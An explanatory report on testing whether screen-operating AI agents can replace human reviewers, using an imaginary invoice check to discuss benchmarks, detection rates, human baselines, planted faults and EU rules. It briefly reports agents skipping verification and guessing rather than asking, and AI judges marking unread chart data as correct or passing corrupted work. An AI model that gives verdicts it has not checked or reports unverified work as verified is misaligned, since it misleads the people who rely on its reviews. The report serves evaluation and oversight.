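# Testing whether AI agents that operate interfaces can replace human reviewers

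## Verification steps, interface agents and what replacing a reviewer means

A verification step is a point in a workflow where a reviewer inspects a piece of work and passes it, stops it or refers it to someone else. For example, an insurance clerk compares a repair bill with photographs of the car, or a software tester opens a new version of a web shop and tries to buy something. People have mostly done these steps when the evidence sits in several programs that do not exchange data, because somebody had to look at the screens. AI models can now read a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, so an organisation can replace the person with one. A model that works this way is an interface agent, which papers also call a computer-use agent or a GUI (graphical user interface) agent.

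Replacing the reviewer means the agent's decision takes effect and nobody looks at the case again unless the agent asks. An agent that only drafts a recommendation for the clerk is an assistant, and the clerk can still catch its errors.

An imaginary company receives 10,000 invoices a month. A clerk opens each invoice in the accounting program, the purchase order in the purchasing program and the delivery record in the warehouse program. She checks that the company ordered the goods at the invoiced price and received the invoiced quantity, then approves the invoice for payment or stops it. In this example, 2% of the invoices, or 200 a month, have faults such as a wrong price or a charge for goods that never came, and the other 9,800 are correct.

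### How an interface agent works

An interface agent works in a loop. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, used on a platform where people can watch two agents attempt the same task side by side. Each run begins with an instruction in ordinary language. The software around the model takes a screenshot of the desktop, 1280 by 720 pixels on this platform, and sends it to the model. The model returns one structured command, such as a click at a certain point or a line of typing. The software carries out the command and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model returns a signal instead of an action. The signal is DONE if the model treats the task as finished, FAIL if it gives up, or CALL_USER if it asks for a person's input.

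To check an invoice, the agent might read the order number off the first screenshot, click on the purchasing program, type the number into the search box, read the agreed price, do the same in the warehouse program, return to the invoice and click "Approve". Then it signals DONE. The verdict is the button the agent clicked, not the DONE signal. A run that ends in FAIL or reaches its step limit has no verdict, so the company has to decide beforehand what happens to those invoices. Sending them to a person is the cautious choice.

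*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The computer has a state *s*, which includes everything in its files and databases, but the agent receives only an observation, the screenshot. The agent takes an action *a*, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution over possible states. A whole run is a sequence τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ), which papers call a trajectory. Partial observability matters for reviewing because an agent can miss information that is in the state. For example, a surcharge on the last line of an invoice is in the state from the beginning, but it enters the observation only if the agent scrolls down.

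A tester can keep the run record, which consists of the stored screenshots, actions and statements from one attempt. For the invoice, the run record shows whether the delivery record appeared on the screen before the agent clicked "Approve".

Companies automated office work long before interface agents existed, mostly with fixed scripts. A programmer specifies in advance which window to open, which field to copy and which two numbers to compare, and the script follows those steps cheaply and exactly every time. It breaks when a supplier moves the total to another corner of the page, or when the order says "96 boxes" and the warehouse has recorded "2 pallets". An interface agent may be able to handle both cases because its model chooses each action from what the screen shows at that moment. But its steps aren't written down in advance, and they can vary between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and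 colleagues study agents that solve a task once and then fail at it on the next run, with the model and task unchanged.

The other alternative is to extract the text of the three documents and give it to a language model to compare. The model then doesn't have to navigate, so there is no risk that it never opens the warehouse program. But someone must build the extraction, and the model won't see anything the extraction drops, such as a handwritten note or a red warning banner. Models do seem to be less accurate when they read from images. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that Claude Mythos 5 answered 67.1% of the questions in OfficeQA Pro, a test on old US Treasury bulletins, from extracted text. Databricks, the company behind the test, reports 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 when it read the same documents as images. The models and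 set-ups differ, so the nine-point gap is only weak evidence, but Anthropic also says that all models score substantially lower when they must parse the raw documents.

Some agents that can operate an interface do much of their work without it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on long office and desktop tasks and reports how they divide their effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between those and the visible interface. An agent with such access may approve an invoice based on a database file, without ever seeing the screen the clerk used to look at. That can be acceptable, but it is a different check from the clerk's, and the tester should know which one the agent performed.

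### False passes, false alarms and the detection rate

A verdict is the reviewer's decision to pass, stop or refer a case. A false pass occurs when the reviewer passes a faulty case, such as an invoice for 100 chairs when the warehouse received 80. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer stops a sound case, for example because the warehouse lists the chairs under another product name. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer stops.

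Suppose the clerk stops 170 of the 200 faulty invoices in a month and mistakenly stops 98 of the 9,800 sound ones. Her detection rate is 85%, which leaves 30 false passes, and her false alarm rate is 1%. A false alarm leads to a phone call and perhaps a late payment, while a false pass means the company pays out money it may never recover. Evaluating her therefore requires both rates, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute when faults are this rare.

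Research papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and it helps to check what "positive" means in each paper. In work on agents it usually means success, so a false pass is a false positive. In medicine or fraud detection it means a detected problem, so a false pass is a false negative.

### Doing a task and checking one

Developers mostly advertise interface agents for doing work rather than checking it. OpenAI's example of high-volume work for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model it released in October 2026, is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). This work fails differently from the clerk's job, though the two sound similar. If the agent skips an invoice or types an amount into the date field, the mistake often leaves a trace, such as a missing entry,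 a rejected input or totals that do not balance. Someone also uses the result later and may notice the mistake.

A false pass leaves the same "approved" status and the same payment as a correct pass, and nobody complains. The company may learn of the error from an audit or an unusually honest supplier, but otherwise it probably won't. False alarms do generate complaints, so in daily business the company hears about invoices the reviewer should have let through and hardly ever about those the reviewer should have stopped. An agent that approves nearly everything would therefore look like a good replacement for months.

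An agent that performs a task can also fail silently. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a final state may look correct even though the agent broke a constraint on the way there. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example from its own quality control. A task asks for the shortest walking route, and a scoring program that only looks at the waypoints would give credit for a driving route. The agent's mistake is visible on the map, and it goes unnoticed only when the checker accepts the route.

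AI models that check answers can accept wrong ones. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from WebArena, an older test with web tasks, in which a language model serving as judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes. The results don't distinguish this mistaken verdict from accurate ones.

### Steps that need a judgement and steps that need a person

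Only the verdict matters in the invoice check. If another reviewer stops the same faulty invoices without stopping more sound ones, the company is as well protected as before.

Other steps exist to establish that a human is present. A train driver presses a button at intervals to show that he is awake, and a witness watches someone sign a will. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out automated programs, has the same purpose, though it works unevenly (one of the runs that Dong, Ma and colleagues examined encountered Google's). If a machine presses the driver's button, even with perfect regularity, the check is gone because the presses no longer show that the driver is awake. Measuring a detection rate would not reveal this.

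Many real verification steps combine a judgement with some other function. A manager's signature on a large payment requires her to judge the payment, and it also shows the auditors that an accountable person has seen it. If an agent signs in her place and nobody tells the auditors, they lose that assurance even when every verdict is right. The error rates defined above cover only the judgement, so before testing an agent, someone has to ask the people who rely on the step what they rely on it for.

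### Where agents stand on general computer tasks

The best-known test of interface agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems in which a program checks the final state of the machine. Cristescu and colleagues report that humans completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best agents completed about 12% when OSWorld came out. *OSWorld 2.0* puts the median length of these tasks at roughly two minutes of human work.

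Agents have surpassed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in a single run without coding actions or a machine-readable description of the screen. This is close to the 85.0% that Anthropic had published for the same model. R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's figure in June alongside 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The human baseline comes from the original OSWorld, so the comparison with humans is rough.

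OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. It has 108 tasks, with a median human working time of about 1.6 hours and an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. It has two scores, which are often mixed up in headlines. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines the full-completion score (also called "binary" or "strict") as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints an agent satisfies per task. The company Steel.dev collects both in a public tracker.

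| Agent | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the benchmark's own team, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The rows can't be ranked reliably because the test conditions differ. Anthropic used the August release of the tasks with further fixes of its own, and it says its results are not directly comparable with those on earlier releases. Claude Opus 5's two entries differ by eight points on full completion, which gives some idea of how much the set-up matters. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task. Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it should be compared with the 77.9% rather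 than the 41.7%. Newsbricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* gives 53.8% for GPT-6.1 Terra on another version, OSWorld 2.1. The table does not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Why these scores do not settle the question about reviewers

Suppose an agent handled 90% of the invoices correctly, about what the best system scores on OSWorld-Verified. It would fail on 1,000 invoices a month. If those included all 200 faulty invoices, its detection rate would be zero. If they were all sound invoices on which the agent got stuck, it would have caught every fault and left the clerk some extra work. The success rate would be 90% in both cases because it does not distinguish missed faults from other errors.

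Partial scores are even less useful here. An agent that reads the invoice and the purchase order but skips the delivery record has done most of the work and still reaches the wrong verdict on the 80 chairs.

One OSWorld 2.0 task comes close to the invoice example. The agent has to file an expense claim: it reads the company's guidelines, gathers receipts from the mailbox, matches them with bank charges, takes account of an email that arrives midway and asks the user when the documents conflict. The matching is much like the clerk's, but the agent is scored on producing a complete claim, while a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a claim they receive. The agents' behavior is more informative than their scores, and it is not encouraging. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that they skip verification, guess when they should ask, and spend under 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing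 them. These were the models of early summer 2026, so the habit may have weakened since.

The benchmarks' scoring also contains errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, using two AI judges and two groups of people to read the records. In 23 of them (15.3%), the mark was wrong because the agent had done the task or the task was impossible in that environment. This suggests that the scores are a little too low. But the audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many runs were wrongly marked as successes, which are the equivalent of a reviewer's false passes. Results in *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) may reflect such errors. It scores agents on some 2,800 intermediate goals instead of the end result, and Claude Opus 5 gets 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap may have several causes, and one may be that agents sometimes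 reach the right end result without all the steps that should lead to it, as a reviewer would if it gave a verdict without inspecting the work.

A human baseline depends heavily on who took the test. In UI-CUBE, people who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple interface tasks but only 61.2% of the complex workflows. The five agents completed 67–85% and 9–19% respectively, but those agents are a year old and their figures have surely changed. The human results are more useful because they show how newcomers perform, which doesn't represent a clerk who has matched invoices for six years. OSWorld's human baseline of 72.36% most likely doesn't represent that clerk either.

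Even the ranking of agents may not carry over from a benchmark to users' own tasks. Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 votes from users who brought their own tasks, and several of the top performers on OSWorld ranked in a different order. A company that uses a leaderboard to choose an agent to review its invoices might therefore not choose the best one for that work.

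## Describing the human step and measuring the people who do it

To judge whether an agent can take over the clerk's work, the company has to know what she does and how well she does it. Its accounting manual may state only that every invoice needs approval, and the company may have had no reason to count her mistakes until now.

### Writing the step down

The tester first watches the clerk for a few days, asks why she stopped the invoices she did, and reads a year of supplier disputes and audit findings to learn which faults she missed.

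He first records the information available to her, which comes from the three programs, the phone on her desk, the colleague in the warehouse and her memory of which supplier bills in pallets. An agent with access to only the programs has less evidence. The company can supply some of what is missing, such as a table of pallet sizes, but has to expect more referrals where it doesn't.

The description then lists the faults that the step is meant to catch, with an example of each and where it appears. A tester can build a case from "the invoiced quantity exceeds the delivered quantity, visible only in the warehouse program", but "incorrect invoice" is too vague to test.

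Passing an item takes more evidence than stopping it. A reviewer can stop an invoice after finding one wrong price, but must compare every line with both the order and the delivery record before passing it. If the description of the step omits this requirement, an agent that checks the first line and approves the rest has technically followed it.

The clerk refers an invoice when the evidence doesn't show whether it is correct, for example because the delivery record is missing. How much doubt justifies a referral depends on what the errors cost. Suppose passing a faulty invoice costs the company €480 on average and stopping a correct one costs €20. If *p* is the probability that an invoice is faulty, passing it has an expected cost of 480*p* and stopping it 20(1 − *p*). Stopping is cheaper once *p* exceeds 20/(20 + 480), or 4%. Suppose the clerk can also refer the invoice to a senior colleague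 who always finds the right answer and whose time costs €12 per referral. Referring the invoice is then cheaper than passing it when *p* is above 2.5%, and cheaper than stopping it when *p* is below 40%. No clerk calculates like this, but she can follow an instruction based on the result, such as to refer an invoice if her kind of doubt about it proves justified one time in twenty.

The same figures put a price on her present work. Her 30 false passes cost €14,400 a month and her 98 false alarms €1,960.

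Medicine manufacturers may soon have to write such descriptions. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft guideline on AI from an international body of medicines inspectorates, calls for a detailed description of the task, including all common and rare variations of the input. An expert in the process has to approve this description before acceptance testing starts. The draft also suggests that a model might mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low, which amounts to a referral.

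An easy way to check the description is to give it to a colleague from another department along with thirty old invoices. Whenever she has to ask a question, the description is missing something the clerk knows.

### What the clerk contributes besides verdicts

The clerk notices things nobody asked her to look for. The price and quantity may match, but she wonders why an office of twelve people needs 100 chairs. A tester can measure some of this by planting faults that aren't on the list, though only faults he can think of.

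Some faults show only across many cases. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed risk ratings for manufacturing incidents. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every incident at one site medium or low. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the model scored its events too low because words such as "sterile" were missing. The human reviewers missed the pattern too, so people don't catch such faults automatically. But a clerk who handles every invoice could notice that one supplier's prices rise slightly each month, while an agent that starts afresh with each invoice can't unless someone gives it the history.

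The clerk's independence is harder to test. She didn't order the chairs and gains nothing if the company pays for them. An agent has no personal interest in the purchase either, but it may run on the same model as the software that entered the invoice. If that model reads a smudged 3 as an 8, it may do so both times. This is called a shared error, and the second system adds no protection against it because it misses the fault for the same reason as the first. A tester can look for shared errors by giving the agent cases that the first system got wrong. This method can't test whether the clerk would resist a manager who wants a favourite supplier paid by Friday.

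She also has the authority to hold a payment until somebody explains it. A test can confirm that the agent clicks "Stop" and that the click blocks the payment, but not whether colleagues will respect the agent's stops as they respected hers. To find that out, the company would have to count how often someone overrides a stop before and after the agent replaces her.

Finally, she is accountable for her approvals. An auditor can ask her two years later why she passed an invoice, and she can lose her job over that approval. Error rates don't measure this accountability, and an agent can't take it on, so the company has to name a person who will answer for the agent's verdicts.

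### How often human reviewers miss faults

Human reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the share of missed targets from 7% to 30%.

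The effect also appears among experts working in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the images showed cancer. They missed a much lower percentage of the cancers than the service had missed in its daily work. Harder images can't explain the difference, since the cancers were the same.

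*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a miss rate of up to 30% among radiologists. For airport baggage screeners, it gives a rate as high as 95%. The 95% figure is the upper end of the range and shouldn't be treated as typical, but it rules out the assumption that a trained screener catches nearly everything.

This is partly because people adjust to what they usually see. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers who rarely see a target look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer targets.

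Researchers have had little success in correcting this. Wolfe's group tried several measures, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those increased false alarms. Another idea is to plant extra cases to keep reviewers alert, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

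All of these people were searching pictures, whereas the invoice clerk mostly compares numbers and words. Her miss rate could be much lower than a radiologist's, and the 15% in the example is made up. But only one invoice in fifty is faulty, so she too may come to expect a match. Even an effect half as large would have serious consequences for testing. Suppose she misses 7% of the faults in a test where half the invoices are faulty, and 30% at her desk. An agent that detects 85% of faults would look worse than her in the test, but would catch 30 more faulty invoices a month than she does at her desk. The company would reject the agent because it had measured the clerk under conditions unlike her normal work.

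### Measuring the human baseline

The human baseline should come from ordinary work. A full-time clerk who handles 10,000 invoices a month has about a minute for each. If the tester gives her fifty invoices and a free afternoon in a quiet room, he measures how well she can do the job under good conditions. That is worth knowing, but the agent would replace the work she does at her usual pace.

A random sample of 500 invoices contains only about ten faulty ones, too few to be useful. The tester can instead mix planted faults into the normal flow, using the method of Evans and colleagues. Adding 50 a month raises the share of faulty invoices only from 2% to about 2.5%, which the reviewer is unlikely to notice. After four months, the tester has her verdicts on 200 planted faults. If she stopped 170 of the faults, her detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 90%.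 With only the first month's 50 faults, the interval would be about twice as wide.

Someone outside the clerk's department keeps the list of planted invoices and cancels payment on any she approves. The company should tell her beforehand that it will run a test during the year, but not which invoices are planted. It should also promise not to use the results against her, since a clerk who fears for her job will stop every invoice that looks slightly odd.

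The agent later has to work on the same cases, so the tester saves the state of all three programs when the reviewer sees each invoice. Otherwise the agent may find a delivery record that arrived a day after her verdict. He also notes when she used the phone, because no agent could have found a fault on the screen if she had to call the warehouse to find it.

#### Blind double review

Planted faults show how well a clerk catches the faults the tester invented. To check how well she catches real ones, the tester can have a second clerk review the same invoices without seeing her verdicts. If he saw them, he would tend to agree with her, and his agreement would be weak evidence that she was right.

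The overlap between the two clerks' lists gives an estimate of how many faulty invoices both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way and call the method capture–recapture. Suppose the first clerk stops 170 faulty invoices, the second stops 160, and 136 are on both lists. The first clerk caught 136 of the second's 160, or 85%. If she also catches 85% of all faulty invoices, there are 170/0.85 = 200 in total. Together the clerks found 194, so both missed about six.

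This works only if the clerks miss faults independently of each other, and they probably don't. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot, such as a surcharge on the last line of a long invoice. This makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low. If 150 invoices were on both lists instead of 136, the estimate would be 181 faults, even if the true number were still 200. The result is therefore best treated as a minimum for what the clerks miss.

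Reviewing a whole month's invoices a second time also takes another month of someone's working time. A company that can't spare that time can repeat the review for just one week's invoices and accept a less precise estimate.

#### Settling disagreements

When the two clerks disagree, a third person decides which verdict was right. She should see the documents and both clerks' reasons but not their names, and she shouldn't simply side with the more senior clerk. Sometimes the documents can't settle the question, and she has to ask the supplier or have somebody count the chairs. The draft Annex 22 requires the labels on test data to be correct to a very high degree, and mentions independent verification by several experts, or laboratory tests, as ways to achieve this.

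She also needs to examine a sample of the invoices they both passed, because both clerks could be wrong. If she can't decide about some invoices even after asking around, the right verdict is to refer them. Labelling them "sound" or "faulty" would penalise a reviewer, human or AI, for recognising a genuine doubt.

The result should include separate error rates for the groups of cases that matter, such as each type of fault, large and small invoices, and new and familiar suppliers. The draft Annex 22 suggests dividing the cases in a similar way. A single average can hide differences between groups, just as an average over all sites would have hidden the result at Bhandari's packaging site.

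### Where the law has a say in replacing a reviewer

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine among the areas concerned. The possible compliance tests it describes range from a simple checklist, which a person who approves everything would pass, to costly experiments on whether the oversight works.

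The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. An agent can't be either of them, however accurate it is. The Act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A recital only explains a rule, so anyone running such a system needs the current wording of Article 14, including any exceptions.

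These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* had reported both dates during negotiations.

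#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

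A process can fall under the article even if a human makes the final decision. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores and sold them to lenders. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that officially only recommends rejecting a loan but has in practice replaced the reviewer, because the employee nearly always follows its recommendation.

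The article may change. The European Commission has proposed an amendment, which the digital rights network EDRi (2026) reads as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change. They agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, so the existing article continues to apply.

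#### Medicine manufacturing

The draft Annex 22 comes closest to a general rule for replacing a human check. Its clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The clause adds that the manufacturer should therefore know how well that process performs. A company that has never measured its inspectors can't show that it meets the requirement. But the clause sets only a minimum. If inspectors miss 30% of defects, a model that also misses 30% would satisfy it.

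Manufacturers may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. But they then have to state that person's responsibility in the task description and monitor the person's training and consistency as they would for any other manual process. Bhandari considers this the harder part, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

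The draft annex would bar interface agents from critical checks, because it rules out large language models, and any model whose output can vary for the same input, wherever patient safety, product quality or data integrity is directly at stake. That exclusion may not last, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether safeguards could make such models acceptable and what human oversight they would still need. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the workshop's announcement, mentions that the 2025 consultation showed signs of support for allowing them. Bhandari says the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for delivering a final text to the Commission.

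The invoice step probably falls outside all of these rules because it concerns goods and payments between companies. An invoice from a self-employed plumber involves an individual, but one delayed payment would rarely have a significant enough effect on him for them to apply.

### The specification for the invoice step

The amounts and rates below belong to the imaginary company.

| Item | Invoice step |
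|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent payment for goods that the company did not order, did not receive or agreed to buy at another price |
| Who relies on it | The finance director and the auditors; both confirm that they rely on the verdict and not on a person having given it |
| What the reviewer sees | The invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, each in its own program, plus a table of pack and pallet sizes |
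| Faults to catch | Wrong price; quantity above the delivery; item missing from the order; surcharge without agreement; second invoice for the same delivery |
| Evidence for a pass | All three records open; every line, including the last, agrees on item, price and quantity |
| Evidence for a stop | The line at fault and the two values that conflict |
| Refer when | A record is missing; units do not convert; a note or warning contradicts the figures; something looks wrong that is not on the list |
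| No verdict | The invoice goes to the clerk, and payment waits |
| Cost of errors | False pass €480, false alarm €20, referral €12 |
| Human baseline | Detection rate 85% (interval 80–90%), false alarm rate 1%, about one minute per invoice, with about 2.5% of invoices faulty during the test |
| Separate results for | Each fault type; invoices above €5,000; suppliers in their first year |
| Outside the test | The head of accounts answers for verdicts; only the finance director may override a stop, and she records why |
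| Legal check | No rule known that reserves the step for a person; the company's lawyer confirms this for self-employed suppliers |
| Approval | The clerk and the head of accounts sign before anyone tests an agent |

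## Building test cases and scoring verdicts

The specification lists the faults that the reviewer has to catch. To find out whether an agent catches them, the tester needs invoices with known correct verdicts. Many of these invoices have to be faulty, because an agent that approves everything would get full marks on a test made up only of correct ones.

### Why the test needs faulty cases

Builders of automatic tests often check them only against correct work. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can miss. The team works for Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating AI models. They had coding models write 603 graders, which are programs that score the work of interface agents. All 603 gave full marks to reference answers known to be correct. The team then corrupted the most important number in the finished document for each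 of 38 tasks, and none of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document. In 25 tasks, the grader still gave full marks. In the other 13, it detected the error but averaged it with many correct details, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

A grader is a reviewer, and an invoice agent could likewise do well on correct invoices without being able to detect errors. The 13 diluted scores are also a reason to avoid partial credit. Approving an invoice with nineteen correct lines and one wrong price is a false pass, and giving the reviewer 95% for that invoice would hide the mistake.

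Shi and colleagues also tried an AI judge, a model that reads the finished work and scores it. It gave half marks to a financial memo that was known to be perfect. The software preparing the judge's input had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct anyway, while stating it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". After the team added a model that reads images, the perfect memo scored 0.98, and a memo with one chart bar pointing the wrong way fell to 0.35. An invoice agent may likewise pass what it hasn't read, so the test should include some faults in places it could overlook, such as a handwritten note on a scanned delivery slip.

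Scale's regular judge also scored three identical copies of one file differently, at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A single run per case can therefore mislead, so the tester should run at least some cases more than once.

Scale has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells evaluation data, and its product documentation describes test environments that come with graders. The 38 tasks came from its own training dataset, and the post recommends Scale's method as the remedy. However, the graders that failed were also Scale's, and anyone with a grader can repeat the experiment by changing one number.

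### Real faults and planted faults

The most realistic faulty invoices are those that suppliers actually sent. The company has only a few, from disputes, audits and the second clerk's blind review, and they include only faults that somebody noticed. The tester therefore also needs planted faults, and he already has the 200 he used to measure the clerk.

Planted faults tend to be easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared both kinds on the same chip designs, with twelve language models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which a language model had introduced while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. This may be because a planted bug often changes a single symbol, while a real one sits in code that was generated to look right.

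*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for a system that turns questions into database queries. Checks by the system's AI judge stopped 70–90% of planted errors, but its overall confidence score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced.

An agent's detection rate on planted faults therefore probably overstates how well it detects real ones, and the tester should report results on real faults separately, even if there are only thirty of them. The clerk's 85% also comes from planted faults, so comparing the two rates is safer than relying on either alone. The comparison is still misleading if planting makes a fault easier to detect for only one of them. For example, an edited digit in a slightly different typeface might alert a clerk but not the agent.

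#### Keeping the original of each altered invoice

To plant a fault, the tester takes a sound invoice from the archive, changes one thing and puts both versions in the test. Including the original lets the tester check whether the agent flags sound invoices as often as faulty ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer support desk and had a small language model judge each run from the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the sound originals just as often.

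An agent that stops every invoice from a foreign supplier would get credit for catching all the faults planted in those invoices, even if it detected none of them. Subtracting the share of original invoices it stops from the share of altered invoices it stops removes this false credit.

#### Checking that a planted fault is a fault

A change meant to introduce a fault may be harmless. If the contract allows prices to vary by 3%, an invoice is still correct after a price is raised by 2%. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, had this problem when he tested the graders of two agent benchmarks. He made correct runs repeat their last action, expecting a duplicate entry, but in 33 of the 48 runs that the grader passed or failed, the repetition added no entry that his independent check could count. Without that check, he might have blamed the grader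 for missing faults that didn't exist.

A change can also create a second fault by accident. If the tester raises the price on one line but not the total, the invoice no longer adds up, and an agent can catch the error without opening the purchase order. The tester therefore has to recalculate the total and the tax.

Having a language model write the faults saves time but makes bad cases harder to find. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test collection in which a length limit had silently cut off one model's texts. The usual statistical checks didn't reveal this, and someone found it only by reading the raw texts. Mechanical edits, such as replacing 80 with 100, can also go wrong, but a program can compare the two versions and confirm what changed.

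A few defective test cases can badly distort the results. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source. All of these apparent misses came from three defective test cases, and without those cases, nine of the twelve models missed none of the remaining bugs.

### Obvious, subtle and cross-program faults

An obvious fault is a €4,000 invoice for a €400 order. If the agent misses this, the tester can stop and look for a basic problem, such as a program that never loaded. A subtle fault might be €12.40 instead of €12.04, or a surcharge on the last of sixty lines. A cross-program fault appears only when the reviewer compares records from different programs, such as an invoice for 100 chairs and a warehouse record of 80.

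The tester can copy the design used in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). For each scientific paper, the AI reviewers received one clean version and three with planted errors. There were four types of error, including mathematical and citation errors, and each type had one subtle, one clear and one blatant example. This design keeps the number of errors per version low, as in real papers, and prevents a type from seeming hard only because all its examples were subtle. Severity is still a matter of opinion, and a "subtle" citation error may be easier to find than a "subtle" mathematical one. The clerk's own results are a better measure of difficulty, because they show which planted faults she missed.

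Every reviewer should also be tested on the same faults. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tests AI auditors of research, mentions that a gap between systems might be due to differences in how difficult the planted errors were. In its experiment with human researchers, everyone received the same corrupted paper.

Cross-program faults deserve a large share of the test because the step exists to catch them and because models seem to do worse on them. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in financial documents. GPT-4o scored 52% on simple errors, such as impossible dates, but 38% on errors that required reasoning across the document, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table. GPT-4o is an old model, and today's models would surely score higher, but they may well still do worse on the second kind of error.

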